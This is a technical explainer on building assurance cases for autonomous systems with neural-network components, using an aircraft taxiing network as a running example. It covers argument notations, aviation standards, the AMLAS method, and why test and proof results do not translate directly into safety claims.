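# Assurance cases for autonomous systems with learned components: deriving claims from engineering evidence and scoring confidence in them

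## What an assurance case is and what a learned component changes

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When that property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Safety cases are now used in rail, road vehicles, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Assurance cases can also address other properties. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes a case for the accuracy of a digital twin (a running computer model) of UK airspace. The developer writes the case, and an assessor or regulator reviews it and accepts or rejects the system.

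The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. Under this definition, test reports give no assurance until somebody explains how they relate to the claim.

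A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "The aircraft stays on the taxiway." Development produces engineering artifacts, such as requirements, models, training data, test logs, proofs and hazard analyses. An artifact becomes evidence when the case author cites it to support a claim. The argument is the chain of smaller claims that connects the evidence to the top-level claim. Context defines a claim's scope, such as which aircraft and which airport it covers. An assumption is a statement that the case author relies on but deliberately leaves unsupported.

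### The running example

Boeing built an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a centreline without a pilot, for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The research literature calls the system TaxiNet, and *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. A neural network uses the image to estimate the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line). A hand-written controller turns those estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

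The network is the learned component, the part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The controller is ordinary software. The operating domain is the set of conditions, such as taxiways, weather and light, in which the whole system is meant to work.

Researchers have set different limits for this system. Fremont and colleagues used Boeing's requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, used 2 metres and treated that limit as a reliability requirement. They defined safety only as not running off the side. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, took 8 metres as the edge of the taxiway and limited the heading error to 35 degrees, because an aircraft at a sharper angle is hard to bring back. Some of the studies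 test on runways and some on taxiways, which makes little difference to the argument. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still used the system as a test case.

Later calculations assume that one taxi run lasts 60 seconds and that the network processes ten frames a second, or 600 frames per run. These figures are illustrative, not taken from a study. For comparison, the simulated Cessna in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) taxied at 5 metres per second and took one image per second, so in one minute it covered 300 metres and gave the network only 60 images.

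### A small argument in two notations

In a deliberately small case for the taxiing aircraft, the top claim is that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Its context is one named taxiway in dry daylight. The author supports the claim by dividing the system into its two main parts, the network and the controller, and making a smaller claim about each. The first is that the network's estimates are accurate enough for the controller. A report of the network's performance on labelled images supports this claim. The second is that the controller, given accurate estimates, keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. A log of simulated runs in which the controller receives the aircraft's true position supports this claim. The author assumes that the camera and the steering gear work.

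Most authors draw such an argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard. The table compares the two, following the Safety-Critical Systems Club's (SCSC's) *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.

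| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE | In the taxiing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | The aircraft stays on the taxiway |
| Step of reasoning | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Divide the system into network and controller |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Image test report; simulation log |
| Context | Context | Text within the claim | One named taxiway, dry daylight |
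| Assumption | Assumption (oval marked A) | Claim marked as an assumption | Camera and steering gear work |
| Reason for accepting a step | Justification (oval marked J) | Text within the argument | The controller learns its position only from the network |

CAE and GSN differ mostly in emphasis. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, observes that CAE authors focus more on explaining why each step holds, sometimes at length, while GSN authors rely on the structure of the diagram to convey the main argument.

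Either way, a reader should closely examine the step that splits the top claim in two. The split is valid only if, when the camera and steering gear work, the aircraft can leave the taxiway only because of an error in the network or the controller. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) would have the author state that condition as a separate claim, which they call a "side claim" (spelled "sideclaim" here), and support it with evidence. An icy surface would make this sideclaim false, so the context has to rule out ice. "Accurate enough" is also far too vague for an assessor to check.

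### Following a standard and making a case

The older way to show that aircraft software is fit for use is to follow a process standard. The main one is DO-178C, which US and European authorities accept as a means of meeting their airworthiness rules. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, including some on requirements reviews and the adequacy of testing. The developer produces evidence that it has met each objective, and the authority checks that evidence.

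DO-178C does not explicitly explain why meeting these 71 objectives should make software safe. Rushby tried to reconstruct an explanation for the part that deals with reviewing the software's high-level requirements. Two of that part's seven objectives serve the obvious purpose of the reviews, which is to establish that the software requirements contain everything in the system requirements and nothing extra. He had to work out the purpose of the other five, and he reads some of them as indirect support. For example, if the requirements are verifiable, a reviewer can have more confidence that the comparison with the system requirements was done properly.

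The method still has an excellent record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty software requirements. But that record comes from a certain kind of system, built in a certain way. A developer who wants to depart from the prescribed methods must give a rationale for believing that the alternative still meets the safety objectives, which is hard when the standard offers no rationale of its own for comparison. The 2011 revision names an assurance case as one way to present the developer's rationale.

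Testing cannot fill the gap either, at least for the most critical functions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate no worse than about one in a billion per hour. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the best estimate is a 50% chance that it will run for the same time again. Supporting the required rate would therefore take about a billion hours of failure-free testing, or around 115,000 years. Everyone who certifies an aircraft relies on other reasons to trust it, and an assurance case sets out those reasons for others to inspect.

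Regulators first turned to safety cases after industrial accidents. In Britain a government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that rules should set goals instead of prescribing methods. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Rushby reports that reportable accidents there fell by more than 75% within a decade. Other things also changed offshore in those years, so the figure does not isolate the effect of safety cases.

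The requirement for an explicit argument came from the nuclear industry. In the late 1970s, British engineers were assessing a reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers, and they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative safety reports of the time. So they began to require an argument that connected the evidence to the safety goals.

Machine learning has created a similar difficulty for the many industrial standards that assign each safety function an integrity level according to the risk, then use a table to set the engineering measures required at that level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain why adding rows for machine learning to these tables would not solve this. A function at the highest level may fail at most once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, but learned classifiers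 on common tasks typically err between once in ten and once in a thousand, even after developers apply many of the usual measures. An assurance case lets the developer argue from the whole design, for example that a plausibility check catches most of the network's errors before they reach the controller.

Developers of autonomous vehicles have largely accepted this reasoning, and new standards such as UL 4600 build on assurance cases. Aviation regulators have been slower. In 2022, Adler and Klaes found no explicit mention of assurance cases in the machine-learning guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

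One reason for caution about assurance cases is that a one-off case may have no readers beyond its developers and the certifying authority, whereas committees of experts spend years on a document like DO-178C. Rushby calls this his largest concern, and recommends starting from templates that the wider community has scrutinised. The auditors and industry experts whom Adler and Klaes consulted worried that two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case. They also noted that a checklist can be quicker and cheaper, and that very few people know both safety engineering and data science. Moving to cases shifts much of the expert judgement from the committee to the individual assessor, who may not be equipped for it.

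### What a learned component changes

With ordinary software, engineers write requirements for the program, derive code from them, and trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. This method fails for the taxiing network because, although engineers can require the aircraft to "stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline", nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels mean "one metre to the left". The developers instead supply thousands of labelled images, and this training data serves as the specification, even for conditions that nobody thought to photograph.

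Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe problems with applying DO-178C to neural networks. Engineers cannot trace requirements to a network's weights, because the weights mean nothing to a human reader. Testers of ordinary programs measure thoroughness by how much of the code their tests exercise, but every input to a network exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test image can score 100%. EASA (2026) makes the broader point that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and process that produced it.

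In a study by Fremont and colleagues, Boeing gave university researchers a trained version of TaxiNet without telling them which images it had been trained on. The researchers ran it more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, at random times between 6 am and 6 pm, in varied weather, from starting points up to 8 metres off the centreline. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line inside ten seconds and stay there. It passed in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

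The system did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. It veered off where an intersecting runway hid the markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. They also re-ran failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. The system passed every time, so the network's estimates were at fault. Inspecting the controller's code would not have revealed any of these problems.

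The researchers then retrained the network. One new network, trained on the same number of images but with more variety, passed 82% of runs and left the runway in 3.9%. A second, which differed only in how the researchers sampled the training conditions, passed 83% but left the runway in only 0.6%. The second network still failed at the intersection. Developers retrain often, and for assurance purposes each retrained network is a new component, so test results for its predecessor do not automatically carry over. Asaadi and colleagues accordingly warn that a change to a learned component can invalidate a case that an assessor has already accepted.

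Aviation does not yet have a settled standard for learned components. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyzes why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. ED-324, the standard intended to fill that gap, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's target publication date is 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in items at the two highest levels of criticality.

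### Two separate questions

A diagram of the taxiing case can be complete while its top claim is false. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, so an assessor has to ask which claims the evidence supports. Păsăreanu and colleagues had 11,108 test images for TaxiNet, which directly support a claim about how the network performed on them. To make a claim about an aircraft in service, they had to assume that the images were representative of what the camera would see and that conditions would not drift over time.

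The assessor must also decide how strongly to believe each claim, and Herd and colleagues note that notations such as GSN generally provide no rule for doing so. Confidence here means the degree of justified belief that a claim is true, which is different from a probability stated in the claim. For example, two assessors might consider the same claim that the aircraft has less than a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the taxiway during a 60-second run. One might be nearly certain of it after years of flawless service, while the other might doubt it because every test took place at noon.

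## Stating the top-level claim and working down to the learned component

An assessor cannot use evidence to accept or reject a top-level claim such as "the taxiing system is adequately safe," which is roughly what most people would write first for the taxiing aircraft. The claim doesn't define "adequately" or specify the airport and weather. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates at Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl, give almost the same wording as an example of a claim that is too vague.

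Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a single top-level claim for every AI system in the US Department of Defense: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk for its whole life. This is better, but it is really a form with blanks for the scope, the outcomes, the risk and the lifetime. A completed version for the taxiing aircraft might read as follows, with invented release numbers and limits:

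> Release 4.1 of the taxiing system, with network build 27, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the paved surface of taxiway A during a 60-second taxi run, in dry daylight with visibility above 5 km and unobscured markings. The claim lapses after 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the network, camera, controller, markings or operating limits.

The claim includes a build number because a retrained network is a new component. Some developers cannot provide one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on another company's language model, which the supplier may update without notice.

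Whether the claim is true can depend on the operating domain. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, report how small networks performed on simulated runway images. A network trained only on afternoon images had a combined squared error of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 15.7, still four to six times the error in the other conditions. Without the word "daylight", the claim would also cover operation at night.

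The acceptance criterion is the hardest part of the claim to specify. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, list three sources for it: the performance of an existing system, an existing standard, and the judgement of experts and users. The one-in-a-million figure comes from *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, by Denney and Pai (2024), who use it as an example and do not explain how a regulator would arrive at it.

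Denney and Pai also show how to derive a limit for one set of conditions from the overall figure. If 10% of taxi runs take place on a wet runway at dusk in low visibility, a million runs include 100,000 of these, so they set the limit there at one excursion in 100,000 runs. This step needs care, because that limit alone allows one excursion per million runs overall, which leaves no allowance for the other 90% of runs. The overall allowance has to be divided among all the conditions.

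The claim also needs an end date, because operators change how they use a system. Denney and Pai give an example of what they call practical drift, in which an operator permits wider offsets from the centreline in good weather to clear the runway faster. No accident follows, so nobody notices that the risk has gone up.

### What standards and vehicle developers do

Driverless-vehicle companies publish much broader claims. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, claims that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It divides this into five claims: that the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Waymo, the robotaxi company, aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk." It sorts hazards by whether they come from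 the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or the operation of the fleet, and sets acceptance criteria for them.

"Acceptably" and "unreasonable" are no more precise than "adequately." This is harmless if the claims underneath give specific numbers. But these documents mostly describe the structure of the companies' cases without the full evidence, so an outsider can judge how each company divided the problem but not whether it solved it.

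The standards allow developers to do this. UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out. It does not set an acceptable level of risk. Bloomfield and colleagues class it as an approach that sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, addresses the learned component in more detail. It requires the developer to derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and to argue that the AI meets them.

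### From the hazard to the network

Working down from the top-level claim starts with a hazard. In Denney and Pai's example, obscured centreline markings or a faulty controller can cause the aircraft to exceed its permitted offset from the centreline, and it may then run off the side. Barriers against this include a monitor, a backup for the perception function and emergency braking.

The barriers determine how good the network has to be. Suppose that network errors are the only cause of excursions, that the backup misses one dangerous error in 100, and that emergency braking fails one time in 100. These figures are invented. If *p* is the chance that the network makes a dangerous error during a taxi run, the chance of an excursion is

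*p* × 1/100 × 1/100.

To keep this at one in a million, *p* can be as high as one in 100, which is a far easier requirement for a neural network to meet than one in a million. The multiplication is sound only if the failures are independent, so the assurance case needs a sideclaim that they are. Fog could easily make that sideclaim false by blinding the camera and the monitor together.

The next step is to define which errors are dangerous. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) treats the network as a sensor and breaks "reliable estimates of cross-track error" into smaller properties. The estimates should be accurate, their error should not drift over a sequence of images, and abnormal inputs should not disrupt them. A broken sensor should give either no output or an explicit error. But Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement,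 so they could report only the distribution of the network's errors. They did not link those errors to the chance that the aircraft exceeds its permitted offset, which they left for future work.

For the running example, the requirement might be that at most one taxi run in 100 contains ten consecutive frames with an error above one metre. Ten frames last one second, during which an aircraft at 5 metres per second travels 5 metres. The author would have to show, probably by simulating the controller, that shorter or smaller errors are harmless. A requirement on average error over a set of images would be easier to test, but the average can be low even if all the bad frames are consecutive.

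Paul and colleagues carry a similar chain down to the training data. Their system is hypothetical and uses three cameras, each with its own network, to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after landing. They identify failures at three levels:

- The whole system may lose lateral steering or steer incorrectly.
- The perception subsystems may supply no correction data, or dangerously misleading data.
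- A network may mishandle a slightly distorted image, or its input filter may reject an unfamiliar one and leave it with no output.

The requirements also work down from the subsystem to the network and its training data. The perception subsystem must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, and the network must do so whenever it receives a filtered image. The training data must cover all known natural variations that can affect the output. None of these example requirements has an accuracy figure, so a network that computed the angle inaccurately would arguably comply.

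### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for doing this systematically. It takes the system's safety requirements as input and produces a safety case for the learned component. The table follows *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | What it produces | Claim it feeds |
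|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, free of machine-learning terms | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model; validation results | These requirements capture the intent of the component's requirements, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; separate development, internal test and verification sets | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
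| 4. Learning | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The way the developers built the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and formal proofs where feasible | The model meets each requirement on unfamiliar inputs |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the platform; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system |

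Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a car that must recognise stop signs. In stage 1 they require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, to report a non-existent sign in under 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They base such figures on the number of signs the car will meet, its stopping distance, and the number of frames it gets of each sign. Whether the figures are adequate depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate of false detections would allow one every ten seconds, so the software that acts on the detections must not brake because of a detection in a single frame.

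In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues replace all three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its boxes fit. It is easy to measure, but a detector that misses signs could still reach the threshold if its boxes fit well. Paterson and colleagues say the developer must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. They also say a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, and Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 that a system can pass on one measure and still behave in unintended ways. Three separate thresholds would make the example stronger.

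The model must also reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Each of these six features has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. Stage 3 requires images of every viable combination. In the example, the developers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They also discover that the images come from Germany, and remove those of signs that British roads do not have.

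For verification, the developers favour difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and keep the data away from the team that trains the model. Stage 6 matters because deployment can change the model. In the example, the developers must store the network's weights at lower precision for the car's small computer, so they repeat the verification tests on that computer.

Problems at any stage can send developers back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. After deployment, its developers found a hazard they had not foreseen: the system could correctly detect cancer in a sample but mark too little of the tissue. They had to revisit the hazard analysis that stage 1 depends on.

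Other teams have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system and for a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. These cases show that people can use the method, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues themselves say that how to define precise measures for the model's safety requirements, and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, are open questions. AMLAS also assumes that the requirements it receives from the system level are correct, so their correctness has to be argued in the case for the whole aircraft.

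### Reusing arguments

Each AMLAS stage has an argument pattern in GSN, with blanks for the details of the system. Lee and colleagues distinguish a pattern, a reusable fragment of argument, from a template, a blueprint for a complete case, though many writers use the two words interchangeably.

The Adelard templates of 2021 were an early attempt at such structures for autonomous systems with learned components. They use CAE and cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, learned sensors and changes over time. One reusable step is especially helpful for the taxiing case. It replaces a claim that a component has some property with a claim that it meets a list of requirements, and adds a sideclaim that the list is well-defined, complete and valid. An author could apply this step to the claim that "the network's estimates are accurate enough", but would then have to justify the list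 of requirements.

Bloomfield and colleagues contrast two kinds of template. One is like a standard will form, where someone else has done all the thinking and the user fills in the names. The other provides scaffolding and leaves the difficult reasoning to the user. They chose scaffolding because they thought authors in this field still needed to work out and explain their own understanding of the system.

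Newer patterns deal with hazards that the taxiing aircraft does not have. Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving actions. A passenger could tell a VLA-driven car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) provide one pattern for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by driving situation, such as overtaking or crossing an intersection, because the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

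To support the second pattern, Yu and colleagues extend the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. This is useful because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern. They give safe events no risk rating, reasoning that these events involve no hazard. But wrongly refusing a safe instruction can be hazardous, for instance when a passenger asks the car to pull over because of smoke. Their case study covers SimLingo, a driving model, only in a simulator. Its top-level claim is that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe", which brings back the original problem of vagueness.

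Patterns save work and spread good practice, but they also make it easy to produce a case without thinking. Paterson and colleagues warn that inappropriate reuse can be dangerous. In their example, an author fills the blank for the system description with the title of a report, and the diagram then looks complete whether or not the report is any good. The procedure that Yu and colleagues propose fills in every pattern in a library, then searches the system's documents for suitable evidence for each of the lowest claims. It has no explicit step for when the search finds nothing, although they say the lowest claims can reveal remaining gaps. An author who fixes the claims first and then looks for support will be tempted to accept whatever turns up, and software that fills in patterns automatically makes this even easier to do.

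### Requirements that no evidence can meet

Even careful authors can derive a requirement that nobody could show to be met. Paul and colleagues require training data that cover all known variations in the foreseeable operating conditions, but they expect those conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes. A network may therefore receive an ordinary image unlike anything in its training data and give a wrong answer. They conclude that other parts of the aircraft may have to catch such errors. In their example, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three perception inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check would miss the error if the same glare or worn paint led all three networks to the same wrong answer.

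Numerical targets can have the same problem. Suppose we ignored the barriers in the taxiing case and assumed that any single bad frame could send the aircraft off the taxiway. Dividing one in a million by the 600 frames in a run gives a permitted error rate of about 1.7 in a billion per frame. If frames were independent, showing an error rate below *p* with 95% statistical confidence would take about 3/*p* frames without an error. That is 1.8 billion frames, or nearly six years of continuous taxiing, whereas the test set that Paul and colleagues describe has 26,396 images.

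With the barriers included, the network can be allowed to make a dangerous error in one run in 100, and by the same formula, showing that it meets this limit takes about 300 error-free runs. That many runs is feasible, which is a good reason to work out the architecture before setting requirements on the network. But 300 runs are enough only if the backup and the brakes fail independently of the network, which testing each part separately cannot establish.

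## Why test results do not translate directly into claims

A log of 300 taxi runs without a dangerous error directly supports only a claim about those 300 runs. The assurance case needs a claim about future runs, on other days and in different lighting. A diagram that simply links the log to that claim leaves out the inference from the recorded runs to future ones.

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) makes the step from evidence to claim explicit by splitting it in two. The evidence first supports a measured claim, which states only what the evidence is. An argument then connects the measured claim to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the system. If this argument is sound only under certain conditions, a sideclaim states them.

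*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example from ordinary software. Testers run a program against its requirements and record how much of its code the tests exercise. The measured claim is that the tests reached the specified coverage. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging code that a fault might activate. The sideclaim supporting the step from the measured claim to the useful one might be that the testers measured coverage on the code that actually runs rather than the source code. By default, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the measured claim as certain given the evidence, so almost all the doubt falls on that step.

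A wartime case shows how easily people skip that step. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. The planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Armouring the fuselage because it had more holes would have ignored the planes that did not return. Planes could return with heavy fuselage damage, but those with heavy engine damage had probably been lost. Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

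### Accuracy per image and safety per run

A reported accuracy of 99.9% for the taxiing network would mean little unless the report defined a correct estimate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats the network as a classifier that sorts the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide. If the aircraft were 1.5 metres left of the centreline and the network placed it 1.5 metres right, the estimate would count as correct despite the 3-metre error, because both positions fall in the central band. If the network instead placed it 1.7 metres left, the estimate would count as wrong, because it falls in the next band.

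For the running example, a frame is wrong if its error exceeds one metre, and the aircraft is in danger only after ten wrong frames in a row. One frame in 1,000 is wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that ten particular frames are all wrong is (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. A run of 600 frames has 591 places where a sequence of ten can start, so the chance of a dangerous sequence is about

591 × 10⁻³⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²⁸.

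That is 6 in 10²⁸ runs, which no fleet would ever see.

Now suppose that errors always arrive in blocks of ten. An average run still contains 600 × 1/1,000 = 0.6 wrong frames, or 0.06 blocks. About 6% of runs therefore contain a dangerous sequence, six times the limit of one run in 100 derived earlier for this network. The accuracy is still 99.9%, but even a network with 99% accuracy would be far safer if its errors were independent.

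Real errors are likely to cluster in consecutive frames. At 5 metres per second and ten frames a second, the aircraft moves half a metre between frames, so consecutive images are nearly the same. In tests by Fremont and colleagues, an intersecting runway hid the markings for many frames. A test on shuffled images cannot reveal this clustering, but a fairly small test on complete runs can. If 6% of runs contained a dangerous sequence, the chance of seeing none in 50 runs would be less than 5%.

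Researchers on road vehicles have started to measure how long errors last as well as how many occur. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two systems that detect and track cars. One produced more false tracks (40,172 against 36,239), but its average false track caused a smaller loss of speed (0.99 metres per second against 1.66). That system therefore probably caused less needless slowing overall. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines the quality of a detection, its relevance to a possible collision and the time it took into one score. A single score makes systems easy to compare, but a designer of barriers would still need the three parts separately.

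### Test images and the operating domain

Measured accuracy also depends on where the images come from. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to recognise German road signs. It correctly classified 96.5% of German test images, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the testers had removed all sign types that Germany does not have. All three figures are correct, but a developer who wants to deploy the network in Belgium needs the Belgian one.

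The mix of conditions can mislead even when the test set includes every condition. Suppose that 98% of the taxiing images show clear daylight, where the network errs on 0.05% of frames, and 2% show a low sun, where it errs on 2.5%. The overall error rate is about 0.1%, which gives the familiar 99.9%. At an airport where 40% of taxi runs take place under a low sun, the same network would err on about 1% of frames, ten times as many. (These figures are invented.)

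An author can correct for a known difference like this by reweighting the results, but not for a condition missing from the test set, such as an intersecting runway that no one photographed. The step to a useful claim therefore needs a sideclaim that the test images include the conditions that matter, in known proportions. Evidence for this sideclaim has to come from surveys of the airport and records of its traffic and weather, because the network's test results cannot support it.

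### A proved property and the property needed

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, so it seems to avoid the problem of sampling. For image networks, researchers most often prove local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ from those of a particular image *x* by no more than a small limit ε.

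The limits on how much the input may change are usually tiny. One set of problems in the competition that Kaulen and colleagues report lets each pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range, which is a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. The two networks in that set classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly, so a proof that a network's answer is stable does not show that the answer is right. Another set tests small camera movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the taxiing aircraft moves 50,000 times as far between two frames.

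The taxiing case needs a different property, that the estimates are accurate wherever the aircraft is on the taxiway and in all permitted light. Nobody can write down the set of images this covers. The competition's own taxiing problem avoids this by replacing the camera with a second neural network, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Tools can then reason about these four inputs instead of every pixel. They try to prove that the steering output stays within a margin of a simpler linear model's output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the same problem.

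A successful proof would support a measured claim about the generator and the controller together. A useful claim about the aircraft also needs a sideclaim that the generator can produce everything relevant that the real camera would see. If the generator never learned to produce the aircraft's own shadow, the proof does not cover shadows, which caused some of the original system's errors. The useful claim also needs an argument that staying close to the linear model keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

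Even a case that relies on a mathematical proof needs sideclaims about the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer and the reliability of the verification tool. The organisers of the 2025 competition found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Three of the seven tools also gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

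### The network and the whole aircraft

On the taxiway, the network's errors affect which images it receives next, but a test on stored images does not capture this. If an error steers the aircraft 6 metres off the centreline, the camera photographs the taxiway from an angle that may be rare in the training data, which makes another error more likely. A network can therefore do well on images taken near the centreline and still be unable to recover from its own errors.

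The controller also affects which errors matter. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the steering command for the taxiing aircraft depends on

−0.74 *p* − 0.44 *θ*,

where *p* is the network's estimate of the cross-track error and *θ* its estimate of the heading error. If the network overestimates *p* by 1 and underestimates *θ* by about 1.7, the two errors cancel and the aircraft steers correctly. If it overestimates both by the same amounts, the errors add up. Separate accuracy figures for the two outputs would be identical in these two cases.

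The developer has to analyse the loop from position to image, estimate, steering and new position, or find a property of the network that is sufficient for the rest of the loop to work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a formally proved property of a model gives practical assurance only when somebody connects it to the surrounding system's requirements. One way to do this is with contracts, which state what a component guarantees under given assumptions.

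The aircraft can also perform better than the network's test results suggest, because the barriers may catch the network's errors. Neither a good nor a poor component result is therefore enough to judge the whole aircraft.

### The tested network and its replacement

Suppose the developers retrain the network to handle intersecting runways, and the new version also scores 99.9%. The two versions may be wrong on entirely different images, and the new errors may be clustered, whereas the old ones were scattered. Similar scores also do not mean similar safety. The two retrained networks of Fremont and colleagues had almost equal pass rates, but the aircraft left the runway far more often with one than with the other.

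Bloomfield and Rushby recommend storing test results in a package with the versions of the software and requirements, the test platform, and the method for generating and judging the tests. A checksum can then bind the package so that nobody mixes results from different versions. For a learned component, the package should also identify the exact weights and training data. These details expose a mismatch between the tested network and the deployed one, but whoever writes the assurance case still has to argue which results remain valid.

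Some evidence remains valid after the network is retrained. A proof about the controller still holds if the controller's code and the proof's assumptions have not changed. Developers can also rerun image tests quickly, but if they keep retraining until the score on the same images improves, they gradually fit the network to those images, and the score will overstate its performance elsewhere. Runs on a real taxiway are much more expensive to repeat, and the count of error-free runs goes back to zero unless developers can argue that the new network is at least as good as the old one.

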